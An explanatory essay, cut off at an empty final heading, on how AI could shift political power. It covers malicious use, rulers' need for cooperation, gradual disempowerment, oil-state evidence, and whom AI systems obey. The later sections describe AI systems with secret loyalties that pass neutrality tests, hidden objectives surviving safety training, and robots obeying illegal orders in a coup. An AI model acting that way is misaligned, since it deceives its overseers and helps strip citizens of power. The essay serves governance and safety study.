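# How AI could shift the political balance of power, and the long-term implications of its malicious use

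## What political power rests on, and what counts as malicious use of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is digital technology that performs tasks people usually think require intelligence, such as recognizing a face, writing a program or planning a project. It can affect political power in two ways. Governments, companies and movements can use it to do work they have needed other people for, and whoever depends on fewer people has fewer people to satisfy. It also gives criminals, states and small groups new means of attack. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) surveyed those means in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and wrote that their long-term implications were unclear. The two overlap because an attack can weaken a government or give it a reason to rule more harshly, and the attacker can be a government.

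### Power and its four supports

The usual definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts this for the study of AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, including over the resistance of others. Unlike Weber's, this definition also covers an actor who meets no resistance, perhaps because the people who might have resisted did not know what was going on or had come to want the same thing. AI might help to bring about either situation, so the wider definition suits the subject better. Political power is the ability to secure the outcomes one favors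 in collective decisions, even against resistance. It becomes more concentrated when decisions that bind everyone need the agreement or cooperation of fewer people.

Weber thought the concept of power very broad, since almost any personal quality might help someone prevail in some situation. He therefore singled out a narrower relation, in which a given group of people will probably obey a given command. A big bank that can dictate terms to smaller banks has power over them, but it commands them only if it can expect them to obey its orders simply because they are orders. The same distinction applies to AI companies, since a government could come to depend heavily on one without ever taking an order from it.

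A government's power rests on force, administration, economic output, and information and belief. This list follows the sociologist Michael Mann, whose theory Domhoff explains in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. Mann traced power to military, political, economic and ideological organization. Soldiers and police supply force. Officials and judges supply administration, which is roughly what Mann meant by political organization, the work of making rules for a territory and settling disputes within it. Workers and firms produce what the state taxes. Clergy, teachers, journalists and the operators of online platforms influence what people know and whose commands they regard as rightful.

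Mann treated force and administration as separate, rather than as a single thing called the state, because the earliest states had little or no military capability, most later ones did not control every armed body in their territory, and an army with its own organization can overthrow the government it serves. He also denied that any of the four supports is the basic one. Each can turn into the others, as when a rich faction buys political influence or an army takes over a government. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides the fourth support into power over what counts as fact and power over how people interpret the facts, and identifies these as the two areas where AI's influence is now most obvious.

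### Why even dictators need cooperation

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that rulers have no power of their own and depend on the skills, resources and obedience of a great many people in the society they govern. A ruler who wants more detailed control needs more helpers. Punishing those who refuse to help doesn't remove the dependence, since somebody has to carry out the punishments, and something other than fear of punishment has to hold that group together. Weber had similarly observed that pay and personal advantage alone don't bind a ruler's staff reliably, so rulers also try to cultivate the belief that they have a right to rule.

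Bangladesh in August 2024 is an ordinary example. Sheikh Hasina had led the country for fifteen years and had won another term that January, in an election that the main opposition boycotted. On Sunday, August 4, at least 91 people died in clashes, and a nationwide curfew followed. That night the army chief, General Waker-Uz-Zaman, met with other generals online. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024), a Reuters report, cites two serving officers who said the generals decided their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Zaman told Hasina's office that the soldiers could not carry out the lockdown, and on Monday she fled to India. The European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, also reports the army's refusal, and adds that curfews had come with orders to shoot violators on sight. The army still had the same weapons,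 but its officers were no longer willing to have them used.

A refusal to obey can matter even when it comes from people outside combat roles. In October 2025 a unit of Madagascar's army called CAPSAT sided with protesters and urged the other security forces to refuse orders to shoot. President Andry Rajoelina reportedly left the country the next day. CAPSAT is not a front-line unit. It manages the army's personnel, administration and logistics, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025). The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, which is a reason not to idealize such refusals. The power to refuse belongs to whoever the ruler needs, and that may be officers with business interests rather than the public.

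One can also take Sharp's theory too far. Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, calls it a consent theory, but it counts even passive acquiescence as consent, which is a thin sort of consent. As Weber noted, people may submit because they are weak and see no acceptable alternative, and a ruler whose staff shares the ruler's interests may be secure enough to stop even pretending to be legitimate. Sharp conceded something close to this when he said that a united ruling minority can deal one by one with subjects who lack organizations of their own. So a ruler needs only a winning coalition, the supporters whose backing keeps the ruler in office, and enough people to do the work.

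Even the most secure ruler in Weber's account has human bodyguards, and AI raises the question of whether they have to be human. Stead and Hobbs suggest that a head of state or a company's leader might one day use loyal AI systems to carry out decisions directly, without the generals, officials or executives who can now object. The careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that anyone who needs a large human workforce also needs to persuade it that the work is at least acceptable.

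### Four shifts that people run together

A claim that AI concentrates power should specify who gains power and over whom. Rulers might gain power relative to their citizens, companies relative to governments, or one country relative to another. Small groups, including terrorists, criminal gangs and dissidents, might also gain power relative to states. Earlier technologies shifted several of these balances at once. According to 80,000 Hours, factory machinery shifted power from landowners to the owners of capital, and from other countries to the industrializing ones.

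The same AI system can strengthen a government against one rival and weaken it against another. For example, a government might rent an AI system from a foreign company to search camera footage and messages for signs of organized opposition. It would gain power over its citizens but become dependent on the company, which could raise the price or switch the system off, and probably on the company's home country, which could order the company to do so. If the company then made the model open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it, the government would no longer depend on the company. But the opposition could also get a copy, and so could someone planning a bombing. Whether power has become more concentrated depends on which rivals are compared, and two people who disagree about it may be comparing different pairs.

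Social media had this mixed character before the present wave of AI. Brundage and colleagues observed that it helped protesters and rebel groups reach sympathizers abroad, but also helped governments monitor public moods and manipulate what people saw. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, warns that neither wide nor narrow access to AI is automatically safe. Wide access makes dangerous capabilities harder to monitor, and narrow access may give a few organizations disproportionate authority. Much then depends on whether other people can contest the decisions of those who have the capability.

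### The 2018 report and the meaning of malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017 and appeared a year later. Miles Brundage, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, are listed first among its 26 authors. Their co-authors included researchers from the AI company OpenAI; the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online; and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. GovAI's page on the paper lists nine other institutions.

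Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computers and their users, such as automated hacking and fraudulent messages that a machine tailors to each victim. Physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines, and attacks that make machines such as self-driving cars crash. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked evidence. The group thought these political dangers were most serious in authoritarian states, but feared they could also undermine truthful public debate in democracies.

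The group chose to consider only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, a period that ended in 2023, and only deliberate attacks on somebody's security. They left out mass unemployment, careless races between developers, and the control of AI by companies or states, though they called these dangers real and urgent. Their remark that the long-term implications were "not clear" therefore concerned malicious uses alone, and they added that these uses "only scratch the surface" of what AI would mean for politics. They also did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain in the end, because too much depended on how the technology progressed, what attackers chose to do and how everyone else responded.

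"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" uses what it calls a loose definition of malicious use, which includes all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. A slightly different definition is easier to apply, in which malicious use is the use of AI by a person, group or state with intent to harm others or violate their rights. Mentioning rights helps because repressive governments also use the word "security" to justify what they do to their critics.

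Intent separates malicious use from accidents, in which a system causes harm that nobody wanted. A company that releases a system after ignoring warnings about it intends no harm, yet it seems odd to call the result a mere accident. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places such negligence between the two categories. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replies that people do call something an accident while blaming someone for it, as they blamed Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft. Negligence is not malicious use under the definition above, even when it is blameworthy.

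Malicious use also differs from misaligned AI acting on its own. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not choose, so it could take power without any human intending it to. In malicious use, a person directs the AI and gains any power it wins. Deliberately giving a capable system a destructive goal is malicious use, even if the system then works for weeks without further instructions.

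Lawful use of AI can also shift power without anyone meaning harm. Suppose every firm in a country replaces its workers with AI to save money, and the government comes to draw its taxes from a few AI companies rather than from wages. Citizens would lose a source of influence. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds "structure" to accidents and misuse as a category for risks of this general kind. GovAI's summary of the essay, published under the same title, includes the possibility that AI will destabilize nuclear deterrence among the examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks include labor market disruption, according to *International AI safety report 2026* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

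### Three hard cases

If an interior minister orders the police to use AI to identify everyone who attended a peaceful protest, in order to punish them or frighten them out of protesting again, that is malicious use even if the country's law permits it, because the definition refers to rights and not to legality. The minister does not have to think of the order as a violation of rights. Intending the punishment or intimidation is enough. The harm begins before anyone is arrested. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites work by the political scientists Frantz and Kendall-Taylor on how surveillance changes what people expect to suffer for political activity. Using the same software to find a bomber would be ordinary police work. This definition needs a standard of rights from outside the country's own law, and governments disagree about that standard. But relying on the country's own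 law seems worse, because a government could then pass a statute so that any repression no longer counted as malicious use.

Government propaganda is harder to classify. Governments argue for their policies all the time, and having AI write the advertisements doesn't make them malicious. Fabricating a video of an opposition leader or running thousands of fake accounts to make a policy look popular is malicious, because both deceive citizens about things they have a right to judge for themselves. Many cases fall in between, such as true but one-sided messages that a government openly sends to the people most susceptible to them. The definition doesn't settle every such case, but it focuses on deception and coercion, which are at least easier to establish than an official's state of mind.

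Lobbying by a company is the easiest of the three to classify and perhaps the most important. Suppose an AI developer uses its own models to draft amendments, predict how legislators will vote and prepare a tailored argument for each of them. If the arguments are honest and the company declares its lobbying, this is not malicious use, but it might shift more power than a large number of frauds. It would become malicious if the company invented citizens to send letters of support, but the company may not need to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that AI can alter relations of power even when it behaves exactly as its operators intend. A government that prepared only for malicious use would have no defense against this kind of lobbying.

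### What AI can do in December 2026

Some arguments about AI and political power concern existing systems, and others concern future ones. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report concluded that agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to complete tasks, complemented human workers rather than replacing them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relates that agents could do a variety of software engineering with limited oversight, but not the range of complex tasks and long-term planning that many jobs involve. This already understates their software abilities. As of December, agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which also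 hold stronger models than those they sell. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best public frontier models, the most capable general systems of the day. Arguments about using AI for surveillance, persuasion, hacking and lobbying therefore concern existing systems. But no government can yet run its army, police and tax offices without large numbers of people, and no economy can do without human workers, so arguments that start from either possibility concern future systems.

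## Governments that no longer need their citizens' work, taxes or military service

Governments can't yet do without large numbers of workers, officials and soldiers, but several writers have asked what would happen to people's rights if they could. Their argument has three premises:

1. Rulers concede rights and public services to people whose cooperation they need.
2. They need most of their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
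3. AI could do the work, produce the taxable income and do much of the fighting.

If governments no longer needed their citizens' work, taxes or military service, rulers would have less reason to make concessions or to keep those they have already made. They wouldn't necessarily withdraw anyone's rights, because people also keep to political arrangements out of habit, conviction and respect for law. Much of the disagreement is about how long those reasons would last on their own.

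### Why rulers make concessions

The best-developed account of the first premise is winning-coalition theory, also known as selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). An earlier and shorter statement, *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001), assumes that leaders want to stay in office and spend public money to that end. The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it included nearly every citizen, though each had a tiny chance of rising to prominence.

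A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and protection from the law, or with public goods, such as courts and schools, which benefit everyone. The larger the coalition of supporters, the less each one gets from a given amount spent on private goods. Suppose a ruler has $100 million, and can either divide it equally among the coalition or provide a health service worth $1,000 to every resident. With 1,000 supporters, each would get $100,000 in cash, so the ruler will hand out the cash. With a million supporters, each would get only $100, so the ruler will provide the health service. (The two options are equally good for a coalition of 100,000.) A leader who needs many supporters therefore has more reason to govern well than an equally selfish leader who needs few.

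The size of the selectorate affects supporters' loyalty. In an autocracy with rigged elections, almost anyone could replace a member of the coalition, so a supporter who defects to a challenger has little assurance of a place in the next government. Supporters therefore stick with bad rulers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders who wanted only to stay in office would choose a small coalition and a large selectorate if they could design the institutions.

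*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on how well the theory fits autocracies, questions whether its two main concepts are useful where no effective formal rules govern the transfer of power. It may be impossible to tell who belongs to a dictator's coalition until someone leaves it, as the generals in Bangladesh did.

More importantly for AI, the theory doesn't establish that a ruler who needs more workers, taxpayers or soldiers will end up with a larger coalition. It only predicts what a ruler will do given the coalition's size. In a democracy the coalition consists of voters, and people who lose their jobs to machines can still vote. The argument about AI therefore also needs the historical claim that rulers accepted large coalitions because they depended on the public for money and soldiers, and that this dependence still helps to keep coalitions large.

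### The argument applied to AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) accept the historical claim, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, that states invested in schools and extended political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without anyone seizing power. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being indispensable. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of being indispensable is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

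AI could make citizens less necessary to the state in several ways. If AI produces most of a country's income, it will also produce most of the tax revenue, and the government will have less reason to develop its people's skills. If machines do much of the work of soldiers and police, the government will have less reason to worry about antagonizing the population it recruits from, or about officers refusing orders. If AI drafts and interprets legislation, officials and judges will exercise less discretion, and the law may become too complicated for people to use without AI. Governments have ordinary reasons to automate this work. Machines may be cheaper than officials and don't build up independent followings, and a country that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals.

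Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to politics rather than solve it. Citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it for money, so the government would gain leverage over them just as they lost leverage over it. Using the state to protect culture from harmful AI-made content would create a similar problem, since it gives officials more control over what people may say and read.

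Companies can also put pressure on the state through lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A company that replaces its workers with AI can spend part of the savings this way to obtain rules that make further replacement easier. The displaced workers then have less money to oppose it, and can't strike. Kulveit and colleagues think the process might leave people prosperous but without much influence, which they call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain basic necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They believe this loss of influence could become irreversible.

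In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) make a closely related argument by analogy with oil. They predict that powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, as has happened in many resource-rich states. They think that governments and companies look after people who bring them money or who can threaten their hold on power. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine compare this with oil's share of government revenue, which is about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They would take it as a sign that the curse had set in if rich countries began to rely on AI companies for similar shares of their revenue.

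They expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its army and government offices, and it has a reason to develop other industries because its oil will run out. AI could do that work itself, and it won't run out. Drago and Laine mostly expect the people who control AI to end up with the power, at least at first, while Kulveit and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that much of it passes to the AI systems themselves.

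### How much a ruler would concede

As a hypothetical example, suppose a ruler's revenue is 100, and there is a 0.25 probability that unhappy citizens will withhold their share of it by striking, emigrating or evading taxes. Suppose also that concessions would remove this risk. If citizens supply 80 percent of the revenue, the ruler's expected loss is 0.25 × 80 = 20, so the ruler gains from any concessions that cost less than 20. If AI companies come to supply 90 percent and citizens only 10, the expected loss falls to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and concessions are worth no more than that to the ruler. Better organization can't make up the difference, because even if citizens were certain to withhold everything, they could extract no more than 10.

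A fall in citizens' share of revenue greatly reduces their leverage only if the amount they pay also falls, because AI takes their jobs or drives down their wages. Suppose citizens go on paying 80 while AI adds another 720. Their share is again 10 percent, but the expected loss is still 20, and the ruler can now more easily afford to prevent it. A richer ruler can also sit out a strike more easily, so citizens may have slightly less leverage than before. The argument therefore depends on human earnings falling, and forecasts that AI will produce most of a country's income are not enough to establish it.

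### Mass armies and the vote

Technology has both increased and reduced rulers' need for soldiers in the past. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) traces the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The French Revolution seems to have made little difference to levels of mobilization, though it is often thought of as the turning point. In the nineteenth century, railroads made it possible to field and supply far larger armies. By the late twentieth century, weapons could deliver explosives precisely from a distance, which made mass armies less desirable.

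Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, observe that many extensions of the right to vote came during or just after major wars. In their model, conscripts fight hard only if they expect to gain from it. An oligarchy can promise to share its wealth after the war, but its soldiers may have good reason to doubt the promise. Giving them the vote solves the problem because they can then vote for redistribution themselves.

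The historical record is more complex than the model. *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, compared conscription and suffrage around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. It found a relationship between conscription and democratization, but a less straightforward one than earlier accounts often assumed. For example, women gained the vote in many countries that never conscripted them.

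The decline of mass armies is a more awkward case for the argument. The established democracies of Western Europe and North America did not take back the vote when they stopped needing so many soldiers. One might have expected them to if rulers had extended it only because of that need. Their governments still needed people to work and pay taxes, so this doesn't show what happens when every need disappears together. But it does suggest that rights can outlast one of the reasons for granting them by at least several decades.

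### Oil wealth and democracy

Oil states come closer to the situation that Drago and Laine describe. Political scientists call a government a rentier state if it draws much of its revenue from foreign payments, usually for oil, that few of its people help to earn. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether such revenue makes governments less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each government's democracy from 0 to 10 and related the score to the country's fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's previous score.

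A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on the ten-point scale. The effect was larger in poor countries. In the model, a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points in a country of twenty million people with an average income of $800, but by only 0.16 points if the average income were $8,000. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This last result is perhaps the most suggestive for AI, because farming employs many people and mostly pays private producers, whereas an oil well employs few people and often pays the state.

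Ross also tested possible explanations for oil's effect. Controlling for the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes reduced the estimated effect by 17 percent, and controlling for government spending reduced it by 7 percent. The tax mechanism, which is central to the argument about AI, may therefore explain about a sixth of the effect. Ross called these tests suggestive. They also combine personal and corporate taxes, so they can't show whether a government funded mainly by taxes on a few AI companies would behave more like Denmark or more like Kuwait.

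A more basic problem is that countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect in such a model. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) extended this approach to data going back to 1800 and found no evidence that oil wealth prevents democracy. It also examined 53 resource-reliant countries and judged that in 45 of them the resources had helped democracy or made no difference.

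Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person per year became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate with a threshold of $500. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo's tally of 53 countries had no comparison group. Most of those countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress.

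They argue that the change happened because oil money began to reach rulers. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits, but governments then nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts. Andersen and Ross's reading of the evidence is probably the most convincing, although they looked for a break after the dispute had begun, which calls for some caution. The nationalizations are a good independent reason to expect a break, and the result holds for any break year between 1982 and 1990.

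If AI resembles oil in this respect, it matters who collects the profits. A government that taxes AI companies heavily could become less dependent on its citizens. A government that can't tax them, because they are foreign or too powerful, would be more like an oil state of the 1950s. Its citizens might still lose influence, but to the companies rather than the ruler.

The research also mostly concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. There is much less evidence that new revenue undermines established democracies, and Ross noted that large discoveries had no discernible effect like this in Norway, Britain or the United States. In Latin America the relationship may even be reversed. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Perhaps wealthy people have less to fear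 from voters when oil, rather than a tax on their property, pays for public services.

Dictatorships with similar revenue can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how seriously each ruler had to take the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people for long, because AI may make revolts easier to detect and suppress.

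### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that votes, courts and political norms don't rest on economic leverage alone. In the earlier example, suppose that unhappy citizens also have a 5 percent chance of removing the ruler, by vote or revolt, and that the ruler values staying in office at 200. Concessions are then worth 10 more to the ruler, however little tax the citizens pay. When the citizens' share of revenue drops from 80 percent to 10, the value of concessions falls from 30 to 12.5. The drop of 17.5 is the same as before, but citizens keep about 42 percent of their leverage, compared with 12.5 percent when there are no elections or revolts.

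Kulveit and colleagues say elections might continue but expect them to decide less, as politicians come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. A government can also hold elections while depending on only a small coalition for support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point to India, where a local patron could often deliver a bloc of votes, so parties needed to satisfy a few patrons rather than many voters.

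Norway is the usual example of a country whose institutions survived oil wealth. Drago and Laine stress that it had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and they doubt that many countries could copy it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo, another of their examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions were the cause. Norway is also a limited precedent because it never stopped needing most of its citizens to work. In Ross's figures for 1995, fuel exports came to about 13 percent of its GDP, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait.

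Citizens might instead keep their leverage by owning AI companies, directly or through a public fund. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, is worth more than $300,000 per person. Kulveit and colleagues counter with Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Leverage also depends on whether owners can withhold anything. A worker can strike, and a shareholder with enough votes can dismiss a board, but someone who receives a monthly payment from a government-managed fund can do neither and depends on the government to keep paying.

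Automation may also stay partial. Labor has received around 60 percent of US national income for more than a century, through several waves of new machinery, and workers who do the remaining human tasks might become more valuable. In a simplified economic model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise as AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that the danger had passed. And if only a few thousand technicians remained indispensable, only they would have great leverage.

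In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios don't say enough about how societies respond to new technology. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but hardly any that would slow it down, and the people in their scenario are mostly passive. Jedlička thinks this is unlikely given the history of industrial England, where textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included strikes, and the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

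Competition between companies and between states gives gradual scenarios a mechanism, but Jedlička is right that they neglect the forces opposing it. It is unclear how strong those forces would be. The machine-breakers didn't stop the machines, and Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. But the economists Aidt and Franck found some evidence that the Swing Riots influenced the Great Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when the studios still needed writers. Both cases suggest that resistance can work, and that it works better while people still have something to withhold or can make a credible threat. Jedlička doesn't rule out disempowerment, and allows that it could proceed for years before unrest interrupted it.

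### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments first measure the problem by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from that of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue progressively, partly to subsidize human work. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade rules that cost them more money, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind countries that don't. They also suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates to argue for individuals' interests, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

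Drago and Laine place more weight on keeping ordinary people economically useful. In an interview on the Limitless Podcast, they discuss defensive technology, open-source AI, the wider diffusion of AI, and democratization. Diffusion is meant to keep people worth taxing and educating by letting them use AI to run their own businesses. This would work only while a person with an AI system produced more than the AI system alone.

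A guaranteed income would be worth having because it would protect people from poverty, but it wouldn't restore their leverage. The government could threaten to stop the payments, and people would have nothing to withhold in return. Independent courts and elections that can remove a government would do more to restore that leverage. Norway had both before it found oil, and other countries would probably find it easier to strengthen theirs while their governments still need people's work.

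## Whom AI systems obey

A government that replaces soldiers and officials with AI loses people who might have refused an order. Whether anything takes the place of their refusals depends on how the AI systems respond to orders, which somebody has to decide before the systems are used. The generals in Bangladesh decided on the night whether to obey, but a force of machines would act on rules that its developers, its buyers or a legislature had chosen months or years earlier.

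The choice of whom an AI system obeys is political because it affects how many people have to agree before something happens. If the system works for any official who logs in, each official can still decline to give it an instruction, whereas a president who can instruct it directly doesn't have to ask anyone else. Engineers can't stay neutral by leaving the matter out of the design, because a system with no rule for conflicting orders will still do something when it receives them.

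### Four designs and one disputed order

Suppose a president loses an election, alleges fraud and declares a state of emergency. Legislators gather at parliament to certify the result, and the president orders the interior ministry to detain them. The constitutional court has ruled the emergency decree void. The attorney general says the court has no jurisdiction over such decrees, and some respectable lawyers agree. AI agents at the ministry now issue warrants and direct the machines that do most of the police work.

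If the agents obey whoever is using them, the official in charge of them may refuse to order a roundup, as a police commander might today. But the president needs only one willing person for a job that once took hundreds, and can keep replacing officials until one agrees. This design is safer when many officials each control a few agents than when one official controls them all.

If the agents obey the head of the institution, they detain the legislators. This design makes some sense because elected leaders need to be able to command the forces they are responsible for. If a general had attempted a coup against this president, the agents would have ignored the general's orders. But the same design protects whoever holds the office, including someone who has just lost an election.

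Agents that obey the law have to act on somebody's interpretation of it. The legislators stay free if the agents' designers told them to follow the latest court ruling, but go to jail if the designers told them to follow the government's own legal advice. The agents might also form their own view of the constitution, in which case the result depends on how a company trained them. Or they could take no irreversible step while the authorities disagree. That is probably the best option, but it isn't neutral either, because delay would help the legislators on the day of the vote and would also help a president who stayed in the palace after their term expired.

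Agents might be designed to refuse certain acts, such as detaining legislators to stop a vote, no matter who orders them. They could follow such a rule without settling the dispute between the court and the attorney general, which is the main attraction of this design. But someone has to write the list of forbidden acts in advance. A narrow rule would not cover an order to close the roads to the legislature, and a broad one would stop the police from arresting a legislator who had just shot someone. If the rule turned out to be wrong, no lawful authority could override it during the crisis.

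Developers combine these designs. Their models generally follow the user's instructions, within limits set by the developer and the business deploying the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026 that includes a short list of things Claude should never do. One is helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. Such rules don't depend on who holds office, but a developer can rewrite them, and they may not cover every model. Anthropic said its constitution was for general-access models and that some of its specialized models didn't fully fit it.

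### Singular and secret loyalty

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if AI systems served a few people instead of the institutions that use them. An AI system with a singular loyalty openly obeys one person or small group over the law and institutions, as police robots would if they openly put the president's orders above the law. A system with a secret loyalty has a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent owner. For example, police robots might pass every test of neutrality and then side with the head of the company that built them.

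Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. There will probably be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms, especially in armies and governments. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, even if they don't plan to seize power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical constraints as well, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical instructions, including some that could later make a coup possible.

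Correct behavior is also hard to specify in advance. In another scenario, an army buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots obey illegal orders. This is perhaps the most likely way for a singular loyalty to arise, because nobody needs bad intentions or has to defend the decision in public.

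Leaders may also demand loyalty openly. In a hypothetical scenario from the report, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put presidential directives first and check only minimally for legality. Journalists protest and officials resign, but the judiciary, under pressure, lets the president go ahead.

A secret loyalty takes more planning, since somebody has to hide it from colleagues and testers. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk, particularly if they have already replaced their employees with obedient AI systems, leaving few people who might notice. Systems that help to build their successors could pass the hidden loyalty on through several generations, and a later generation could be used in a ministry or an army.

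AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so this chain of inheritance is plausible. But people still direct the research, and they have another chance to discover the problem with each new generation of AI. Both kinds of loyalty would also matter much less if governments and armies continued to rely mainly on people.

Researchers have begun to test whether auditors could find a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a group led by Anthropic researchers trained a model to have one and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew they were taking part in an exercise, and the objective was to please an automated grader, which had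 nothing to do with serving a person. An earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), found that standard safety training could leave hidden behavior in place.

Auditors therefore need deep access, and the developer decides whether to grant it. Forethought recommends that auditors examine a model, its training data and its training code, and that several independent groups try to make the model break its rules. It also recommends security that would stop a company's own executives from tampering, and AI research systems that refuse to help insert secret loyalties.

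### Should AI systems obey the law?

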